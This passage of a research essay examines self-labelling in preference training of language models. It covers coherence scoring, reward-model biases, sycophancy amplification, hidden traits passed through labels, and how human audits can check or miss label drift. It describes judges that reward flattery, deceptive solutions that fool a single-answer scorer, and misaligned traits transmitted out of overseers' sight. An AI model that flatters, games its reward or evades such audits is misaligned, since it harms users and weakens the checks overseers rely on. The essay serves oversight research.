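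The guarantee also requires many labelled examples. It holds with probability 1 − δ, and the proof requires log₂(1/δ) to be much larger than the number of bits needed to describe all the answers. Suppose there are 100 questions with two-bit answers, for a total of 200 bits. If "much larger" means 2,000, the guaranteed accuracy falls by √(4,000/N), where N is the number of labelled examples. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing with fewer than 4,000 examples, all drawn from the same 100 questions. For training with no labels, which is closer to self-labelling, the paper offers only a conjecture supported by a heuristic argument.

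The experiments are small and don't test the theorem directly. In the main one, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct answered 100 GSM8K questions over 40 rounds of resampling, without changing its weights. Averaged over 100 runs, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%, and on separate questions it rose from about 30% to 40%. Meta, which built the model, reports 44.4% on GSM8K with a different prompt, so some of the gain may have come from recovering ability that the starting prompt failed to bring out.

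A test of deliberate deception gives more direct evidence that coherence contains useful information. GPT-5 wrote both honest solutions to difficult mathematics problems and solutions meant to be wrong but convincing. When a model with only 0.6 billion parameters scored each solution alone, it gave the deceptive ones higher probabilities. But the honest ones scored higher when the researchers measured how much related solutions helped predict one another. The researchers don't know whether this measure would work on errors that a model makes naturally, or on a model trained to evade it.

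Checking for coherence can't reliably reveal a mistake that affects all of a model's beliefs, because consistent errors also predict one another. Qiu and colleagues reply that pretraining makes most coherent falsehoods improbable, but they leave open whether pretraining is enough to identify the truth. *CREAM* and *SCIR* don't test this kind of coherence, because they don't check whether answers to different questions fit together.

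The choice of scoring model may matter. One study used language models to score the coherence of eight models' answers, then compared the scores with how highly people rated those eight models on Chatbot Arena. As the scoring models grew larger, the relationship between coherence and ratings improved most for scoring models with only pretraining and least for chat models. The study covered only eight models, and the ratings measure popularity rather than truth. Still, the result suggests that preference training may make a model a worse judge of coherence, which would be a disadvantage for a chat model that labels its own answers.

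*Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) uses the same word for a different approach. Its goal is to find the model closest to the original among those that satisfy a consistency requirement. The finished model must therefore meet that requirement, whereas Qiu and colleagues keep raising a score.

A score of this kind can be over-optimised. When each new answer depended only on the current set of answers, the sampling sometimes collapsed onto a narrow range of coherent but inaccurate answers. Qiu and colleagues reduced this by drawing half of the new answers from the original prompt, which works much like a KL penalty. After many rounds, some of the text also became unnatural. They recommend stopping when accuracy or legibility starts to decline, which developers can detect only if they can measure those qualities separately from coherence.

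## What human overseers keep and lose

A score that a model computes for itself can't show whether the model is growing more confident in good answers or in bad ones. Telling the difference requires outside judgment, and all the schemes described so far rely on some. The table shows where that judgment entered six of them. Some of it came from people and some from other models used in their place.

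| Scheme | Before the first round | During the rounds | Settings and stopping point | Final evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 3,200 human-written answers; human rankings to filter the judging examples and choose the rubric | Prompts from Llama 2-Chat | Claude 2 compared checkpoints | GPT-4; the authors rated answers to 50 prompts |
| Meta-rewarding | The same judging examples and rubric | A length rule, set by hand each round | Researchers ended judge training after two rounds | GPT-4 models; human rankings to test the judge |
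| DICE | GPT-4's labels on about 60,000 pairs | A target of equal average length; replay of GPT-4's labels | Scores on AlpacaEval 2 | GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2 |
| SPA | GPT-4's labels on 2,000 pairs | New UltraFeedback prompts; a 300-token cap | Two or three rounds | GPT-4 models |
| CREAM | About 3,400 Open Assistant examples, no preference labels | Prompts from Open Assistant and five tests | Two rounds in the main experiment | Answer keys |
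| SCIR | 500 human-ranked pairs; two judging prompts | A length penalty on the judge's scores | Three rounds | AlpacaEval 2's judge; answer keys |

People contribute judgments mostly before the first round and after the last. Only DICE reintroduced outside preferences during the rounds, and those came from GPT-4. None of the six papers describes people checking a sample of the pairs the policy had just labelled, which would be the most direct test of whether the policy's standard still matched their own.

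Overseers keep a record they could check. In every scheme but SCIR, the labels stay fixed once DPO starts, so each round leaves a file of several thousand pairs with the model's choices marked. People can read that file and correct or reject it before training starts. Reinforcement learning in which a live policy judges its own answers, as DeepSeek describes for V4, has no natural pause for this.

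### What goes with the separate reward model

An explicit reward model is a separate, fixed model, trained on human labels and used to train the policy. Developers can test it before training anything with it and score the same answers with it in every round. They can also correct it without changing the policy, or reuse it to train a different policy.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested and corrected five reward models in this way. To measure length bias, they had a language model stretch correct answers to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to about 477. They then checked how often each version scored higher than an incorrect answer of ordinary length.

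Their correction works on the vector h that the reward model computes for each answer. They averaged the vectors of the long versions, subtracted the average for the short versions, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that stands for verbosity. Removing that direction from h changes the score, which is the product of h and a learned vector w, to

$$w\cdot\big[h-(p\cdot h)\,p\big] \;=\; w\cdot h-(p\cdot h)(w\cdot p)$$

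The deduction is the answer's verbosity (p·h) times how much the reward model rewards verbosity (w·p). If w·p is 0.5, an answer with a verbosity of 4 loses two points and one with a verbosity of 1 loses half a point. The correction reduced the biases for length, hedging and answer position without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2.

With self-labelling, most of the standard for judging answers is in the policy itself. Developers could apply a similar correction to a copy of the policy that only labels answers, but the next round's labeller would be a newly trained model, which they would have to test and perhaps correct again.

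Some of the grading standard stays outside the model's weights, such as the rubric and any length penalty, and developers can change these between rounds without any training. But the same rubric can produce different grades once the model has changed. The judge in meta-rewarding became more lenient, so a rising average grade is not evidence of better answers. DICE's implicit rewards are even harder to compare over time because the baseline they are measured against changes each round.

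A fixed reward model can become less accurate as the policy trains. Lin and colleagues found that explicit reward models are less accurate on unfamiliar data, and training makes the policy's answers less like the data the reward model was trained on. Developers then need fresh labels for the reward model too.

### Biased reward models and biased people

Explicit reward models have persistent biases of their own. All five that Fein and colleagues tested preferred a plainly stated wrong answer to the same answer preceded by an expression of doubt. When the correct answer included such an expression, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The oldest model favoured verbose answers. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove that bias, penalised verbosity instead and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Two other biases, towards flattery and towards the writing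 style of particular models, persisted despite the correction.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of four reward models and three model judges with those of people. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature, such as padding, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user. Three people judged each pair of answers, with 100 pairs per feature. The models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Model judges chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people. The pairs target known weaknesses, so the conflict rate on ordinary pairs is probably lower. The 39.4% rate fell to 32.5% after the researchers trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer loses.

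People's labels can also be the source of a bias. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), sycophancy means agreeing with a user's false belief. The paper proves that optimising a reward makes such agreement more common whenever agreeing answers are overrepresented among the high-scoring ones. In the simplest case, every agreeing answer earns Δ more than every answer that corrects the user. If the starting policy agrees with a share p of false beliefs, the best policy under the KL penalty agrees with a share

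$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}{p\,e^{\Delta/\beta}+1-p}$$

With Δ = 0.1 and β = 0.1, agreement rises from 30% to 54%. A policy that starts at 1% reaches only 2.7%, so a model that is already sure of its facts is fairly safe. Shapira and colleagues report that such reward gaps were common in their experiments and changed the policy's behaviour in every configuration. They propose penalising agreement in the reward, which requires a way to detect when an answer endorses a false belief.

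Self-labelling wouldn't correct a bias towards sycophancy in the seed labels. In the idealised calculation for DICE, each round adds another r/β to the exponent. If seed training had raised agreement from 30% to 54%, it would reach 76% after one round of self-labelling and 90% after two. These figures come from the formula, and nobody has measured sycophancy across rounds of DICE.

### The case for self-labelling, and the reply

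The simplest argument for self-labelling is that it costs less. At Lambert's prices, human labels for the 10,906 pairs that Yuan and colleagues' policy labelled would have cost at least $11,000, and model labels about $100 or less. Yang, Xerri and colleagues add in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) that human feedback may stop being informative once models match or exceed the people who give it. They ask whether models can ever surpass human ability if their supervision always depends on it.

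The rest of the case for self-labelling is that human labels are imperfect. People often disagree about which answer is better, and their labels can teach a model to flatter. A frozen reward model keeps these faults, whereas a judge that trains along with the policy might correct them. Once the judge is better than the labellers, holding it to their labels would only limit its improvement.

This argument needs evidence that the judge has improved. If a judge disagrees with people on 20% of pairs, it may have detected errors that they missed, or its standard may have drifted. The 20% figure can't distinguish between the two, so someone has to examine the disputed pairs with more time, better tools or more expertise. In mathematics and programming, answer keys and tests can do much of this checking. For advice and essays, only people's judgments can show whether a judge agrees with them. Yang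 and colleagues want automated evaluation to guide the whole process because human evaluation doesn't scale, but the automated evaluator would need the same check.

An outside check is also valuable because its mistakes differ from the policy's. Suppose a policy makes a false claim in 10 of every 100 answers. A reviewer who catches 80% of false claims, whatever their subject, misses two of the 10, but a labeller with the same false beliefs as the policy could miss all of them.

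A separate reward model only partly avoids this. Developers often build one from the same base model as the policy, as DeepSeek did for V3, so the two can share many gaps in knowledge.

### Whether hidden traits can pass through labels

A labeller might also pass on traits that nobody can see in its answers. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model told to love a certain animal could transmit that preference through lists of numbers, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. A second model trained on the lists named the animal as its favourite more often. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reports a strong effect in Qwen 2.5 7B, a weaker one in Gemma 3 4B and almost none in Ministral 8B.

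The effect seems to be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices, but not when they trained all of the model's weights. It also depended on the system prompt. At one LoRA setting, a Qwen model named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. The rate before training was 8.9%. According to *Subliminal Steering* (2026), misaligned behaviour can also pass between models in this way, but the effects are modest and diffuse.

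All of those experiments had one model imitate another's text. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether labels alone are enough. A neutral Qwen 2.5 7B wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. The judge was a second copy of the same model, and it scored each list y by how much an instruction to love an animal raised the list's probability:

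$$\Delta s(y) = \log\pi(y\mid x,\text{animal instruction})-\log\pi(y\mid x,\text{neutral instruction})$$

This score has the same form as an implicit reward, with an instruction in place of preference training. The highest-scoring list became the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring one the rejected answer. The group trained one model on these pairs with DPO and another with the labels reversed, then asked both models 50 questions about their favourite animal. When the judge's animal was the lion, the first model gave it a higher probability than the second did on 96% of questions. The figure was 82% for cats and 52% for pandas, so the labels clearly transmitted the judge's preference for two of the three animals.

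According to the abstract, the effect strengthens over rounds. It did when the models imitated the chosen lists, but with DPO the total effect shrank in the second round for all three animals. The effect also depended on how the judge gave its verdict. When the judge had to name the better list in its output, the corresponding figures were 12% for lions, 0% for cats and 34% for pandas, so if anything the labels pushed in the wrong direction. Results were mixed when the judge already had the preference from earlier training.

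The experiment closest to self-labelling is *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), in which the judge was the student's own base model with an added preference for one animal. Two small student models wrote invented words or numbers and were trained by reinforcement learning on the judge's scores. The preference clearly transferred in 17 of 46 usable combinations of student, judge, text and animals. The transfer disappeared when the researchers removed only the part of the reward that differed between judges with different favourites. They detected no transfer with judges from the other model family or with larger judges.

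The effects were small. A mid-range effect changed the relative probability of two animals by about 7%, and the animals that students named changed in only two combinations, with weak statistical support. Kim and Choi also made judges prefer rude, harsh or persuasive answers. The student's preferences had moved measurably by the end in six of 12 combinations, towards the judge's in four and away from them in two. As a result, the student's choices changed by at most about one percentage point.

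These two experiments show that scores can carry a preference unrelated to the text being scored. Nobody has tested this in self-labelling over several rounds of ordinary chat, so any conclusion about self-labelling is an inference. In both experiments, the judge had a preference that the student lacked. In self-labelling, the labeller and the policy start each round as the same model, so a new trait has less room to appear. But the labels might strengthen a trait the model already has, or help it survive training meant to remove it.

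Implicit rewards look more exposed to this transfer than written grades, since it was clearest with scores computed from probabilities. Kim and Choi also found it important that the judge and student were built from the same model, which is always true in self-labelling. That condition may not matter in every case, though. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer through a teacher's text even between models with different starting weights and architectures.

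### An audit for each round

To measure label accuracy against people, developers can draw a random sample of pairs from each round's file, hide the model's labels and ask people which answer is better. If people agree with a share p of the labels, the number of pairs needed for a 95% margin of error m is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p\,(1-p)}{m^2}$$

With agreement near 80%, p(1 − p) is 0.16, so a margin of error of three points requires about 680 pairs, and one of five points requires about 250. At one to ten dollars per label, the larger sample costs roughly $700 to $7,000 a round. Those 680 pairs would have been 17% of the pairs in Yuan and colleagues' first round and 10% in their second.

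Detecting a change between rounds is harder. With 680 pairs in each round, the margin of error on the difference is 4.2 points, and the audit would detect a real drop of six points about four times out of five. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, a drop in starting agreement from 85% to 81% removed most of the benefit of training, and a drop to 72% caused serious harm. If the thresholds were similar for people judging pairs, this audit would reliably detect the larger drop but often miss the smaller one.

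A saved copy of the first round's labeller makes the comparison more precise. Developers can have it label the current pairs as well. Where the two labellers choose the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so people only need to judge pairs on which they differ. If they differ on a share d of the pairs, and people side with the current labeller on a share q of those, its accuracy is higher by

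$$d\,(2q-1)$$

With d = 10% and q = 60%, the current labeller is two points more accurate than the old one. About 200 human labels are enough to estimate that difference to within 1.4 points. These labels don't measure either labeller's overall accuracy, so overseers still need the random sample.

Human raters disagree with each other, so a model's agreement with one of them can understate its accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time. If every pair has a right answer and the raters err independently and equally often, each rater is right about 84% of the time. Even a perfect labeller would then agree with a single rater on only 84% of pairs, and one that agreed on 80% would be right on about 94%. A majority of three raters would be right 93% of the time but would cost three times as much.

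Other warning signs need no human labels. Developers can track the length of the policy's answers to a fixed set of prompts, and the difference in length between chosen and rejected answers. They can also measure how varied the answers to each prompt are and how many prompts end in ties. If agreement with the first round's labeller falls, the standard has changed, but not necessarily for the worse. Reporting the labeller's agreement with humans separately for pairs in which the longer answer won also helps, because a labeller can have a good average and still be unreliable on those pairs.

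The human labels can go into the next round's training data, as long as the next audit uses new pairs. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) cites earlier theoretical work in which a model that trains on its own outputs moves towards human preferences if people choose among those outputs in every round. Zhang and colleagues prove that this benefit can shrink or reverse when models also train on each other's outputs. The proofs assume a simpler loss function than language models use, but the group's experiments showed the same pattern.

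### What the audit would miss

A sample of 680 pairs is too small to detect rare failures reliably. If the labeller prefers a dangerous answer in one pair out of 1,000, the sample has about an even chance of containing no such pair. Finding none shows only that the rate is below about 0.44%, with 95% confidence.

Agreement also stays high when people and the labeller share a bias. The people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study chose the flattering answer about half the time, so they would not reliably catch a labeller that favours flattery. Tests built so that one answer is better avoid this problem. Fein and colleagues, for example, lengthened correct mathematics answers, which should still beat wrong ones.

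Overseers can't tell by reading two lists of numbers which one will teach a student model to like lions. Kim and Choi propose a check that developers can run before training. The developers tell the judge to favour a named disposition, then its opposite, and measure how its scores for the student's own text change. They also calculate whether that change would push the student towards the disposition. In the 12 combinations with rude, harsh or persuasive judges, the check identified the three with no transfer and the direction in which the other nine first moved. But two of the nine later reversed, and the check only covers dispositions that somebody has thought to name.

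The most serious gap is in answers that people can't judge, such as a long proof or specialist medical advice. Raters can rely on little except fluency, confidence and length, so high agreement with the model's labels may only mean that the model rewards the same things. Experts who can run the code or look up the sources allow an audit to cover more answers, but they cost more per pair. Yuan and colleagues had the model grade itself partly because people struggle to judge such answers. Human audits are therefore likely to be least reliable on the answers where self-labelling could help most.
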